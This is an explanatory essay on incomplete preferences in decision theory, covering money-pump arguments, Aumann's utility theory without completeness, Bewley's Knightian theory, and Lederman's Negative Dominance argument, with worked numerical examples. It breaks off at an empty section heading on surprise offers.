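# Does trade force incomplete preferences to become complete?

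## Incomplete preferences and four ways trade might complete them

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Karni and Vierø (2020) give a medical example in *Comparative Incompleteness*. One treatment is expected to add 20 years to a patient's life at 70 per cent quality of life, and another is expected to add 15 years at 90 per cent. The patient may be unable to say which she prefers, but that does not mean she thinks they are equally good.

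Standard economic theory doesn't allow for preferences like this patient's. Completeness is one of the four axioms behind expected utility theory, in which a rational agent ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of a single utility function. The theory doesn't cover an agent that violates the axiom for even one pair of options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who first derived the theory from axioms, conceded that allowing for incomplete preferences might "even in a way be more realistic". The game theorist Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out what remains of the theory without the axiom. The economist Truman Bewley later proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences keeps what it has until it can get something it prefers. Aumann and Bewley both held that such an agent can be perfectly rational.

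On the opposing view, an agent that is offered enough trades will either do badly by its own standards or end up acting on a complete ranking. Several different arguments fit this description, and we need some definitions to tell them apart.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it considers X at least as good as Y. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines the other preference relations in terms of weak preference.

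- The agent *strictly prefers* X to Y when X is at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X.
- It is *indifferent* between them when each is at least as good as the other.
- It has a *gap* between them when neither is at least as good as the other.

"Prefers" on its own means strictly prefers. Preferences are *transitive* if X is at least as good as Z whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z. They are *complete* if, of any two options, one is at least as good as the other, meaning there are no gaps. A ranking with both properties is a *complete ordering*.

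Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. He likens the agent to a calculator, which can produce any sum on request without storing a table of sums. On this reading, an agent can have complete preferences without having already ranked everything. The patient has a gap, and so violates completeness, only if she would still have no ranking after comparing the options.

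Indifference and gaps are hard to tell apart from outside, because both are symmetrical and in both cases the agent might pick either option. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference in an orderly set of preferences as a gap would make the agent no easier to exploit, so the label alone makes no practical difference. Indifference and gaps differ in how the agent responds to small improvements.

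Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates the test with two pairs of options. The first pair is two pots, each holding ten dollar bills. Adding a dollar to one pot makes the agent prefer that pot, and removing a dollar makes the agent prefer the other. Since any change in value breaks the tie, the agent was indifferent between the original pots. The second pair is a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album. The agent has no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg may not create one, even though the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. In that case, the agent has a gap between the egg and the album.

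The test dates back to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage, and the philosopher Joseph Raz discussed it in the 1980s using a choice between careers in law and music. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) sets out exactly what the test requires. Suppose the agent were indifferent between egg and album. It prefers egg-plus-dollar to egg, so if preference carries across indifference, it would also prefer egg-plus-dollar to album. It does not, so it is not indifferent between egg and album. Since it has no strict preference between them either, it has a preference gap.

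The test assumes that someone who is indifferent between two things will prefer an improved version of one to the other. This follows from transitivity, and someone who rejects transitivity can describe the case without incompleteness. On that description, the agent is indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the egg plus a dollar and the album, but prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Van Hees and colleagues stress that this ranking is complete and contains no cycle of strict preferences, so the test does not prove incompleteness by itself. This matters less for the question about trade, because on either description the agent lacks the complete, transitive ordering that trade is supposed to force on it.

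Karni and Vierø build the test into their definition of indifference, so they don't need it as a separate step. They start with strict preference and count an agent as indifferent between two options only if everything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg but not to the album, so it cannot be indifferent between the egg and the album.

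### Three options, two scales

A small example is enough for most of the arguments. Two utility functions score three options, and each option's pair of scores lists the first function's number and then the second's:

A = (1, 2)
A+ = (2, 3)
B = (3, 1)

The agent prefers one option to another when both functions score it higher. This is the usual way to represent incomplete preferences, with a *set of utility functions* that must agree before the agent has a preference. A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so the agent prefers A+ to A. B scores higher than both A and A+ on the first function and lower than both on the second, so the agent has a gap between B and each of them. Improving A slightly to A+ therefore doesn't settle the choice between it and B.

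The numbers come from *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), in which John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine that they must share one pizza and that each can veto a change of topping. David's score is first in each pair and John's is second; A is mushroom, A+ is pepperoni and B is anchovy. The two scores can equally belong to one person who cares about two things and has no rate of exchange between them. They can also represent two opinions about the facts, since, as Karni and Vierø note, incompleteness can come from unsettled beliefs as well as unsettled tastes.

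If we treat the gaps as ties, no utility function u fits the agent's preferences. A tie between B and A requires u(B) = u(A), and a tie between B and A+ requires u(B) = u(A+). Then u(A) = u(A+), which contradicts the agent's preference for A+ over A.

Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern *strong incompleteness*: the agent prefers one option to another while a third has a gap with both. They show that without this pattern, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences despite the gaps. If the agent has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, it can have none between X and Z either, or the three would form the pattern. The options therefore fall into classes with no preferences inside them, and numbering the classes from worst to best gives a utility function. An agent that faced only A and B, for example, could score them equally. Equal scores no longer work once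 A+ is added, because the agent prefers A+ to A but has a gap between each of them and B.

An agent can nonetheless acquire a complete ordering by filling its gaps. A *completion* is a complete ordering that keeps every preference the agent already has and adds the missing ones. One way to find completions is to average the two scales, with weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second:

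A scores w + 2(1 − w) = 2 − w
A+ scores 2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − w
B scores 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w

A+ scores one point more than A at every weight w, so no choice of w reverses the agent's original preference for A+ over A. The weight changes only where B ranks. B scores higher than A when 1 + 2w > 2 − w, which means w > 1/3, and higher than A+ when 1 + 2w > 3 − w, which means w > 2/3.

| Weight on the first function | Order, best to worst | Scores at a sample weight |
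|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A+, A, B | w = 0.2: A+ 2.8, A 1.8, B 1.4 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | A+, B, A | w = 0.5: A+ 2.5, B 2.0, A 1.5 |
| Above 2/3 | B, A+, A | w = 0.8: B 2.6, A+ 2.2, A 1.2 |

At exactly 1/3, B ties with A, and at exactly 2/3, it ties with A+. These are also completions, since a complete ordering may contain ties, but the three strict orders matter more here. The first is the second function's ranking (John's), the last is the first function's (David's), and the middle one is neither's.

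The exact cut-offs mean little, because they depend on how each function is scaled. Doubling all the second function's scores changes no preference but moves the cut-offs to 1/2 and 4/5. The same three orders remain, because B can only go below A and A+, between them or above them. The agent's preferences don't favour any of these orders over the others, so even a sound argument that the agent must complete its preferences would leave open which completion it should adopt.

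### Four claims about what trade does

Suppose the agent now starts trading. The only exchange it clearly prefers to make is A for A+. It has no preference for or against swapping B for either of the others, in either direction. "Trade forces completion" can mean at least four things about such an agent, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

The boldest claim is that an agent that doesn't complete its preferences suffers a *sure loss*. Suppose the agent starts with A+ and doesn't prefer A+ to B, or B to A. It might trade A+ for B and then B for A, which is worse than the A+ it could have kept. Such a sequence is called a money pump. Gustafsson argues that pumps of this general sort show incomplete preferences to be irrational. Thornley disagrees, because the agent can refuse the last trade without going against any preference. The dispute therefore depends largely on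 whether the agent's preferences require each trade or merely permit it.

A second claim is that the agent *forgoes a sure gain*. Here the agent starts with A and declines every trade it does not positively prefer. Someone offers B for A, and would afterwards have offered A+ for B. The agent declines and keeps A, although the two trades together would have brought it A+. It is no poorer than before, so nobody has exploited it, but it has passed up an improvement by its own standards. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, makes this kind of objection to imprecise beliefs. Suppose the agent's probability for a proposition is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, and it is offered two bets in succession. The first loses $10 if the proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false; the second does the reverse. Taking both yields $5 for certain. But the first bet looks favourable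 only at probabilities below 0.6 and the second only above 0.4, so the agent has a gap between each bet and no bet, and it may decline both.

Petersen (2023) also distinguishes losing from missing out when he defends incomplete preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. He calls an agent opportunistic, which is a stricter condition, if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can be both if it chooses among whole plans by a suitable rule.

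The third claim is that the agent has an *incentive to adopt a completion*. Wentworth and Lorell hold this view and credit the argument to Nate Soares, though four years earlier Wentworth had written that there was nothing wrong with preferences like these. They argue that the two pizza-eaters would both expect to do better if they signed a contract beforehand about which trades to allow. In their example, the contract produces the middle order, A+ over B over A. The expected benefit is a shift in the odds rather than a sure gain, with pepperoni turning up more often and mushroom less, and it depends on which offers the parties expect. The argument does not depend on an exploiter, and it could succeed even if every money pump failed. It also predicts that an agent that starts with gaps in its preferences will actually get rid of them.

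The remaining claim is that the agent's *behaviour comes to fit a completion*, whatever it prefers, so it concerns only what an observer would see. The traditional argument for it is that people do, in the end, make choices, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports as a frequent defence of the completeness axiom. Economists who define preference by choice have little room for gaps, while preference understood as a state of mind is naturally incomplete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) traces this contrast to the economist Michael Mandler. Thornley thinks the argument from choice is a bad one, since an agent can pick arbitrarily between options it doesn't rank without being indifferent between them.

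It is also too quick as an argument about behaviour. Suppose an agent never trades across a gap. It refuses B when it holds A, refuses A+ when it holds B, and accepts A+ when it holds A. If each decision revealed a ranking, A would be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+. A would then be at least as good as A+, but the agent gives up A for A+ whenever it can. None of the completions fits these choices. Defending the claim requires saying more about how the agent chooses, for instance that its earlier choices gradually restrict its later ones until the gaps no longer show. Petersen calls this possibility the Trammelling Concern and argues that some gaps always remain under his own rule.

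## Aumann's theory, and the assumptions that would restore completeness

Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought it describes real people inaccurately, as some of the other axioms do, but unlike them is also hard to accept as a standard for how people ought to choose. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and she may feel unable to reach an honest decision about them. Others are too complex for intuition, and she may prefer not to decide at all. She may also be willing to state her preferences only roughly. Aumann's example is a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed. Standard theory implies a break-even point somewhere in between, but the person won't say where it is, and Aumann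 doubted that rationality requires her to.

Some of these reasons are better than others. If preferences are dispositions, as Gustafsson holds, a person can have preferences over choices she will never face. The cocoa drinker is a harder case, because she has compared the options and still has no break-even point.

### One function or a set of functions

Aumann dropped completeness and kept the other axioms. Two of them matter here besides transitivity. Under *Independence*, an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y if and only if it prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the probability goes to the same third lottery in both cases. An *Archimedean* assumption rules out options that are infinitely better than others. For lotteries over finitely many prizes, there is then at least one utility function u with two properties:

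- u is linear, meaning that the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes.
- If the agent prefers X to Y, then u(X) > u(Y).

The second property also holds in reverse when preferences are complete, but not when they are incomplete, because u gives every option a number and so can rank one option above another even when the agent has a gap between them.

By transitivity, the cocoa drinker prefers the lottery with a 75 per cent chance of tea to the one with a 25 per cent chance. Both lotteries contain a 25 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and differ only in the remaining half, which is tea in one and coffee in the other. By Independence, she therefore prefers tea to coffee. Let u(tea) = 1 and u(coffee) = 0, so that the value of any lottery over the two is its chance of tea. The value of cocoa, c, must be strictly between 0.25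 and 0.75, and any number in that range is consistent with all her stated preferences. She has no preference between cocoa and an even lottery, but u ranks the lottery higher at c = 0.4 and cocoa higher at c = 0.6.

Such functions exist for a geometric reason. With finitely many prizes, a lottery is a list of probabilities, and Independence makes the preference between two lotteries depend only on the direction from one to the other. The directions that the agent counts as improvements form a cone. A linear function increases in half of all directions, so the theorem is equivalent to the claim that the cone fits inside some half of the space. If preferences are complete, the cone fills half the space and only one function works, apart from changes of scale. Incomplete preferences give a narrower cone that fits inside many halves, so many functions work.

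In 1964 Aumann published a correction to two other theorems in the paper, but the existence of u doesn't depend on either. Theorem B was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the agent's preferences, as two do in the pizza example, or if a stronger assumption replaces the Archimedean one. Theorem C needed a corresponding repair.

An agent that maximises one of these functions acts on a completion of its preferences. If the cocoa drinker maximises u with c = 0.4, she takes the lottery whenever the chance of tea is above 40 per cent and the cocoa whenever it is below. As with the weights in the pizza example, her preferences give no reason to choose 0.4 over 0.6.

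The theorem shows that some utility functions never contradict the preferences of an agent with gaps, but it does not show that the agent's choices maximise any of them. Suppose the cocoa drinker takes cocoa over a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of tea, and the next day takes a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of tea over cocoa. The first choice fits only values of c of at least 0.6, and the second only values of at most 0.4. No single function fits both, yet neither choice goes against a preference of hers. If the two choices were successive trades, she would have swapped a 60 per cent chance of tea for a 40 per cent chance, so the theorem does not rule out the losses that the money-pump arguments are about.

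A single function adds preferences that the agent doesn't have, but a set of functions can avoid this. Suppose we use a function for every value of c between 0.25 and 0.75, and count the cocoa drinker as preferring one option to another only if all the functions agree. This recovers her preferences exactly: she prefers cocoa to any lottery with at most a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefers any lottery with at least a 75 per cent chance to cocoa, and has a gap for every lottery in between.

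*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) is part of a line of work on when a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. A set represents an agent's preferences if the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected value under every function in the set. Any preferences represented this way satisfy Independence. Whether such a set exists also depends on the options. One sufficient condition on them is that the space of prizes is compact, which excludes quantities that can grow without limit. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) uses other conditions, including one that limits the dimension of the space instead. Bewley's theory is similar but uses a set of probabilities.

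### Continuity

Expected utility theory is therefore workable without completeness. But some axioms that economists routinely add to it restore completeness even if the agent never trades.

The simplest assumption that would restore completeness is that a break-even point always exists. Suppose the cocoa drinker is indifferent between cocoa and a lottery with some particular chance of tea. Then she prefers every lottery with a higher chance of tea to cocoa, and cocoa to every lottery with a lower chance, so no gap is left. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* notes that Juan Dubra (2011) and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra (2015) proved results of this general kind. A defender of gaps can easily reject the assumption, since Aumann's own example of a gap was a missing break-even point.

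The economist David Schmeidler proved a more surprising result in 1971, using assumptions that look purely technical. Suppose the options form a connected space, meaning one that doesn't fall into separate pieces, and that the agent's weak preferences are transitive. Suppose also that it strictly prefers at least one option to another. Schmeidler's two continuity conditions are these:

- *Weak preferences survive limits.* If X is at least as good as each of a series of options that get closer and closer to Y, then X is at least as good as Y. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".
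- *Strict preferences survive small changes.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers X to every option close enough to Y, and every option close enough to X to Y.

If both conditions hold, the agent's preferences are complete.

The cocoa drinker shows why a gap must violate one of the two conditions. Suppose the chance of tea rises slowly from 25 per cent, and let e be the chance at which her preference for cocoa ends and a gap begins. At e she can't be indifferent or prefer the lottery, because she would then prefer every lottery above e to cocoa, and there would be no gap. So at e she either prefers cocoa or has a gap. If she prefers cocoa, the slightest increase in the chance of tea ends a strict preference, which violates the second condition. If she has a gap, cocoa is at least as good as every lottery just below e but not at least as good as the lottery at e, which violates the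 first.

Defenders of gaps who use a set of functions give up the second condition. They keep the first, because each function is continuous and so "at least as high under every function" carries over to limits. On the two scales from the pizza example, an option that scores (1, 2) is then better than one that scores (1, 1), because it is level on the first scale and ahead on the second. If its first score drops to 0.999, the preference disappears. We should expect this of someone with no rate of exchange between the two scales, since for her no loss on one scale is small enough to ignore, though it seems odd if we expect preferences to change smoothly. The alternative is to require a strictly higher score on both scales for a preference, as the pizza example did. That keeps the second condition and gives up the first, because (1.001, 2) then beats (1, 1) but (1, 2) doesn't. Neither choice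 looks irrational, so the theorem gives little reason to think that rational preferences must be complete. It does show that a modeller who assumes full continuity for convenience has also assumed completeness.

### Independence and Negative Dominance

A more serious challenge comes from Independence itself. The philosopher Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines a person called Mira who loves both marbles and matchsticks and has no settled rate of exchange between them. She values each of them linearly, so a tenth marble adds about as much as a fourth, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. Write (x, y) for a gain of x matchsticks and y marbles. Mira can have (1, 1) for certain, or an even lottery over (4, 0) and (0, 4). (Lederman's own lottery gives her four of one thing and takes two of the other, and the alternative is to keep what she has. The structure is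 the same.)

Suppose a set of functions represents her preferences, each putting some weight w between 0 and 1 on matchsticks and 1 − w on marbles:

(1, 1) scores w + (1 − w) = 1
(4, 0) scores 4w
(0, 4) scores 4(1 − w)
the lottery scores ½ · 4w + ½ · 4(1 − w) = 2

The lottery beats (1, 1) at every weight, so Mira prefers it. But (4, 0) beats (1, 1) only when w is above 1/4, and (0, 4) beats it only when w is below 3/4, so she can't rank either prize against (1, 1). She therefore prefers the lottery even though she knows it will give her a prize she doesn't prefer to (1, 1).

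Mira's preference violates what Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*, the principle that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. If preferences are complete, this reduces to the undisputed principle that a lottery can't be better than another if its best prize is no better than the other's worst. Lederman thinks Negative Dominance is just as plausible without completeness. Mira doesn't care about lotteries as such, so it seems that only a preference for something she might win could explain her preference for this one. If she could choose directly among (1, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 4), she would be unable to decide. It would be strange if her difficulty vanished once a coin flip replaced the last two options.

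One possible objection is that averaging ignores how the goods are combined. The lottery over (4, 0) and (0, 4) has the same average prize, (2, 2), as a lottery over (4, 4) and (0, 0), but in the first lottery Mira gets many of one good only by getting none of the other. Lederman's main argument is designed to avoid this objection. It takes averages only in games where a single good varies, which is all that valuing a good linearly and being neutral about risk involves, and it relies on Independence for the remaining steps. With the numbers adapted to this example, the argument uses two games, each decided by one roll of a fair four-sided die.

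| Roll | First game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| 4 | (1, −2) | (4, −1) |

1. Rolls 1 and 2 of the first game differ only in matchsticks and average (1, 1). Rolls 3 and 4 differ only in marbles and also average (1, 1). Mira is indifferent between each pair and a certain (1, 1), so by Independence she is indifferent between the whole game and (1, 1).
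2. The improved game has better prizes on rolls 2 and 4 and the same prizes on the others. By Independence, she prefers it to the first game, and so to (1, 1).
3. Rolls 1 and 4 of the improved game both give four matchsticks, and their marbles average zero, so she values that pair as (4, 0). Rolls 2 and 3 both give four marbles, and their matchsticks average zero, so she values that pair as (0, 4). By Independence, she is indifferent between the improved game and the even lottery over (4, 0) and (0, 4).
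4. She therefore prefers the even lottery to (1, 1), which violates Negative Dominance.

The conflict also arises for agents with more complex preferences than Mira's. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman derives it for agents who are averse to risk within a single good or who value each further unit less. It also arises if the agent will accept some exchanges between goods, such as a hundred marbles for one matchstick, as long as enough gaps remain in the agent's preferences.

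If Mira completed her preferences, her preference for the lottery would have an ordinary explanation, because she would prefer at least one of the prizes to (1, 1). This holds for any single weight w, since every w is either above 1/4 or below 3/4. This is an argument for completeness that involves no trade and no exploiter, and anyone who defends incomplete preferences against it has to give up something else.

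One option is to give up Negative Dominance and keep the set of functions. All the functions agree that at least one prize is better than (1, 1), and disagree only about which. If Mira's preferences have gaps because it is indeterminate which complete ranking is correct, then the lottery is determinately better than (1, 1), even though neither prize is determinately better. Mira can reasonably care about that. Lederman sketches this defence himself, but points out that it won't help people who think the goods themselves are incomparable, rather than that their ranking is indeterminate. On their view, Mira has to value some feature of the lottery as a whole, and it is unclear why she should.

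The other option is to give up Independence. Lederman shows that a fairly strong theory remains, in which an agent values a lottery at its average only if it can rank all the prizes against each other. It can rank (4, 4) against (−2, −2), but not (4, 0) against (0, 4), so it may choose (1, 1) over an even lottery between the last two. The theory also includes *Stochastic Dominance*, which requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if we can match up equal portions of their probability so that the first lottery's prize is at least as good in every match and better in some. These principles are consistent with Negative Dominance. But Lederman hasn't found a utility formula for such preferences. And in the standard examples of Independence failing, which go back to the economist Maurice Allais, mixing lotteries changes how safe they are, and people care about safety. Nothing similar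 explains why Independence fails here.

Someone could also keep both principles by enlarging the set of functions to include every function that never falls when x or y rises. One of these assigns 1 to options with at least one matchstick and one marble and 0 to everything else, so it ranks (1, 1) above the lottery. Another assigns 0 to options with at most one of each and 1 to everything else, so it ranks the lottery above (1, 1). The agent then has a gap between (1, 1) and the lottery, and Negative Dominance holds. But unlike Mira, this agent doesn't value each good linearly, and Lederman sees no reason why a rational person couldn't be like Mira.

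Each of these replies has a drawback, but each lets an agent keep both incomplete preferences and a consistent theory of choice. The conflict makes incomplete preferences harder to defend but does not show that they are irrational.

### Two lives and a coin flip

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses Negative Dominance to argue against incompleteness in value rather than in preference. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life gets slightly better. Suppose also that a coin flip decides how two people will live.

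| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person artist, second banker | First person banker, second artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, with slightly better lives | Both bankers |

Each outcome of Lottery 1 contains one life of each kind, and each outcome of Lottery 2 contains two lives of the same kind. If the lives are incomparable, it seems that every outcome of the first lottery is incomparable with every outcome of the second. Lottery 2 then isn't better, by Negative Dominance. But Lottery 1 gives each person an even chance of the two ordinary lives, while Lottery 2 gives each person an even chance of the improved artist's life and the banker's life. Lottery 2 is plainly better for both people, so it is better overall by a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call *Personal Good*. They take this contradiction as an argument that the lives were comparable all along.

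Personal Good is a weak principle. It applies only when each person has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, and it counts one lottery as better for a person only if that lottery stochastically dominates the other. Some egalitarians still reject it, but a concern for equality gives little reason to do so here, because only Lottery 2 gives both people the same life.

Tarsney and colleagues think that a defender of incomparability should give up Negative Dominance instead, and that this is especially natural for someone who sees incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an artist's life is worth a, a banker's is worth b, the improvement adds d, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the two lives. Lottery 1 is worth a + b however the coin lands. Lottery 2 is worth 2(a + d) on heads and 2b on tails, which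 averages a + b + d. Lottery 2 is therefore better by d whatever a and b are, and only the ranking of the individual outcomes depends on a and b. The same defence worked for Mira's lottery, but here it has some independent support, because Lottery 2 is better for each of the people affected. Matchsticks and marbles have no interests, so Personal Good can't be used to defend Mira's preference.

### The dollar in the right-hand box

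A defender who gives up Negative Dominance must also give up a more demanding principle, which many philosophers have found attractive. It comes from a puzzle in Caspar Hare's 2010 paper *Take the Sugar*. Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe the puzzle this way in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. You have a gap between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't close it. Someone flips a coin to decide which item goes in the left box and which in the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. You can't see which item is in which box, and you may take one box.

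| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A and a dollar | B and a dollar |
| Take the left box | B | A |

You may obviously take the right box, but Hare asks whether you must. If you looked inside, you would have no preference between the boxes, whatever you saw, so it seems permissible to take the left one. But each box gives you an even chance of A and of B, and only the right one comes with a dollar.

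Hare's favoured theory, *prospectism*, permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected value under some completion of your preferences. Under every completion, the right box is better by the value of a dollar, so prospectism requires you to take it. Hare also developed a rival theory, *deferentialism*, which lets you use a different completion for each way the coin might have landed. You can then favour B in the first column and A in the second, so the left box is permissible.

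Bales and colleagues side with the left-box argument. They call an action competitive if its result is no worse than that of any alternative, however the world turns out. Their criterion, *Competitiveness*, is that all such actions are permissible. They don't offer a full theory of choice, but they argue that any adequate theory must meet this criterion, and prospectism doesn't.

They make two main replies to Hare. The first concerns the claim that the dollar is a reason to take the right box and that nothing favours the left. They reply that, in each column, getting the dollar means giving up an item that you don't rank below what you get. In another of their examples, counting separate reasons leads to the wrong choice. Suppose A is a voucher for a suit shop and B is a voucher for a casual clothes shop. On heads, the right box holds A, a suit and a dollar, and the left box holds B and a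 suit. On tails, the right box holds B and a dollar, and the left box holds A. You strongly prefer the casual voucher together with a suit to everything else. Both boxes give the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right one has the dollar, but you should surely take the left because only it can give you the casual voucher and a suit together.

Their second reply is that prospectism's answer depends on the odds being perfectly balanced. Suppose a die decides the contents, and A has a one in six chance of being in the right box. Prospectism now permits you to take the left box, because under any completion that values A at over $1.50 more than B, the better chance of A outweighs the dollar. Bales and colleagues find this sensitivity suspicious. It is less suspicious than they suggest, since the left box now offers a much better chance of A than the right one does.

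The best reply to Competitiveness uses Stochastic Dominance, as the philosopher Ralf Bader has argued. The right box has a one-half chance of giving A and a dollar, and the left box has a one-half chance of giving A. The right box is better in this comparison and in the matching one for B. So we can permit the left box only if we care about which coin result goes with which prize, even though the options differ only in the chances of the prizes. Bales and colleagues accept this and deny that the chances determine what is permissible.

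Lederman's further objection is harder to accept in this way. Mira chooses between two games on a fair coin. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The first game is worth nothing to her on average and the second is worth one marble, so she prefers the second. But compared with the first game, the second leaves her four matchsticks better off and two marbles worse off on heads, and four marbles better off and four matchsticks worse off on tails. She has a gap in both cases, so Competitiveness permits her to take the first game. It therefore overrides the standard way of valuing games in which only one good varies, where her gaps shouldn't matter. Deferentialism goes further and permits her to turn down an even chance of gaining a hundred matchsticks or losing one, because she may value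 matchsticks at almost nothing if she wins and very highly if she loses.

Negative Dominance doesn't have these consequences. It doesn't apply to Hare's boxes, because A with a dollar is better than A alone, even though the two never occur on the same coin result. Lederman concludes that defenders of gaps should give up Competitiveness and can keep Negative Dominance if they are willing to do without Independence.

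## Bewley's theory: keep what you have unless the offer is better

Aumann's theory describes what an agent with gaps in its preferences prefers, but not what it does when it has to choose between options it can't rank. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes that it carries on as before unless it prefers the alternative. He first circulated the paper in 1986, after failing to explain rigid wages and layoffs with the usual tools of economics. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

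Part of Bewley's motivation was that people rarely bet on their disagreements. Suppose two colleagues have the same goals and the same information but favour different decisions. If each has a single probability for every event, and those probabilities settle which decision is best, then their probabilities must differ, and some bet would look favourable to both. But people seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks, although they disagree about joint decisions all the time. Bewley suggests this is because many of them don't have single probabilities.

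### A set of probabilities

In Bewley's theory, exactly one of finitely many possible states of the world is true, and a gamble gives the agent an amount of utility in each state. Bewley assumes that strict preference is transitive and survives small changes, that more utility is better, that Independence holds, and that the agent takes objectively known probabilities at face value. By his Theorem 1, there is then a closed convex set of probability distributions over the states, and the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set includes its boundary. With two states, the set is a range of probabilities for the first state, including the endpoints. If the set has only one member, the agent's preferences are complete and the standard theory applies.

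The numbers from the pizza example can also represent payoffs in two states, with w as the probability of the first state. If the agent's range for w runs from 0.2 to 0.8, it has the same gaps as before, because the range includes both cut-offs, 1/3 and 2/3. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, every probability in it gives the order A+, B, A, so there are no gaps between these three options.

In this theory, all gaps in preferences come from beliefs. Bewley's Theorem 2 derives the utility function as well as the probabilities, but it assumes that the agent can rank any two prizes once the agent knows the state. The theorem doesn't cover someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music even with all the facts, though she can still follow Bewley's rule about when to change course.

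To see how the rule affects trade, suppose an agent thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6. These endpoints are its *lower* and *upper probabilities* for rain. A ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the stakes are small enough for utility to be proportional to money. If p is the probability of rain and a is the price in dollars:

buying the ticket gains p − a on average
selling the ticket gains a − p on average

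The agent prefers buying to doing nothing only if p − a is positive at every p in its range, so the price must be below 30 cents. It prefers selling only if a − p is positive throughout the range, so the price must be above 60 cents. At any price from 30 to 60 cents, it neither buys nor sells. An agent with a single probability of 0.45 would buy at any price below 45 cents and sell at any price above it.

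This also explains how people can disagree without betting. Suppose a second agent's range for rain is 0.5 to 0.8. That agent buys only below 50 cents, and the first agent sells only above 60, so they can't agree on a price. If the second agent's range were 0.7 to 0.9, both would trade at 65 cents. In general, two such agents bet on an event only if one's lower probability is above the other's upper one.

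Because Theorem 1 assumes Independence, Bewley's agent can violate Negative Dominance in the same way as Mira. Bewley doesn't think his axioms describe people accurately. He adopts them to show that incomplete preferences are compatible with very demanding standards of rationality, and says that the theory needs much less. Strict preference must be transitive, more must be better, and a preferred gamble must have a higher expected value under every distribution in some set, though a gamble that meets this last condition needn't be preferred.

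### Does choice reveal preference?

Bewley thinks the argument from choice confuses two senses of rationality, and he accepts only the first. In the first sense, people are rational if they use reason and the available information to further their own interests and values, so that when they have a preference, their behaviour serves it. In the second, people are rational if all their behaviour maximises some preference.

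Bewley objects mainly that the second idea is probably false unless we make it true by definition. If choosing something is enough to count as preferring it, then people do what they want even when someone threatens them with violence. Economists could avoid this by requiring preferences to be orderly, but Bewley thinks everyday life is too full of inconsistent choices and unresolved conflicts for that to work. He also warns that treating the two ideas as one puts the more plausible idea at risk, because evidence of inconsistent choices would then seem to show that people don't pursue their interests.

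The second idea also rules out gaps. Suppose a person chooses law over music and is then offered a small bribe to switch. Someone who infers preferences from choices will say that she is indifferent if she accepts and that she prefers law if she refuses. On Bewley's view, her refusal doesn't show that she prefers law. She may have a gap between law and music-plus-bribe, in which case her preferences don't explain her choice. She might even choose the other way tomorrow, which would be irrational only if both choices were supposed to serve one unchanging goal.

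This makes the theory less informative. It excludes choices that go against a preference, but it doesn't predict which of the remaining options the agent will take. Two people with identical preferences may choose differently without either wanting to switch to the other's choice. Bewley admits that this could count as a defect. It would be a serious one if an agent could explain away any awkward sequence of choices by appealing to gaps in its preferences. The theory's testable predictions come mostly from *inertia*, the assumption that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers.

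### Surprise offers

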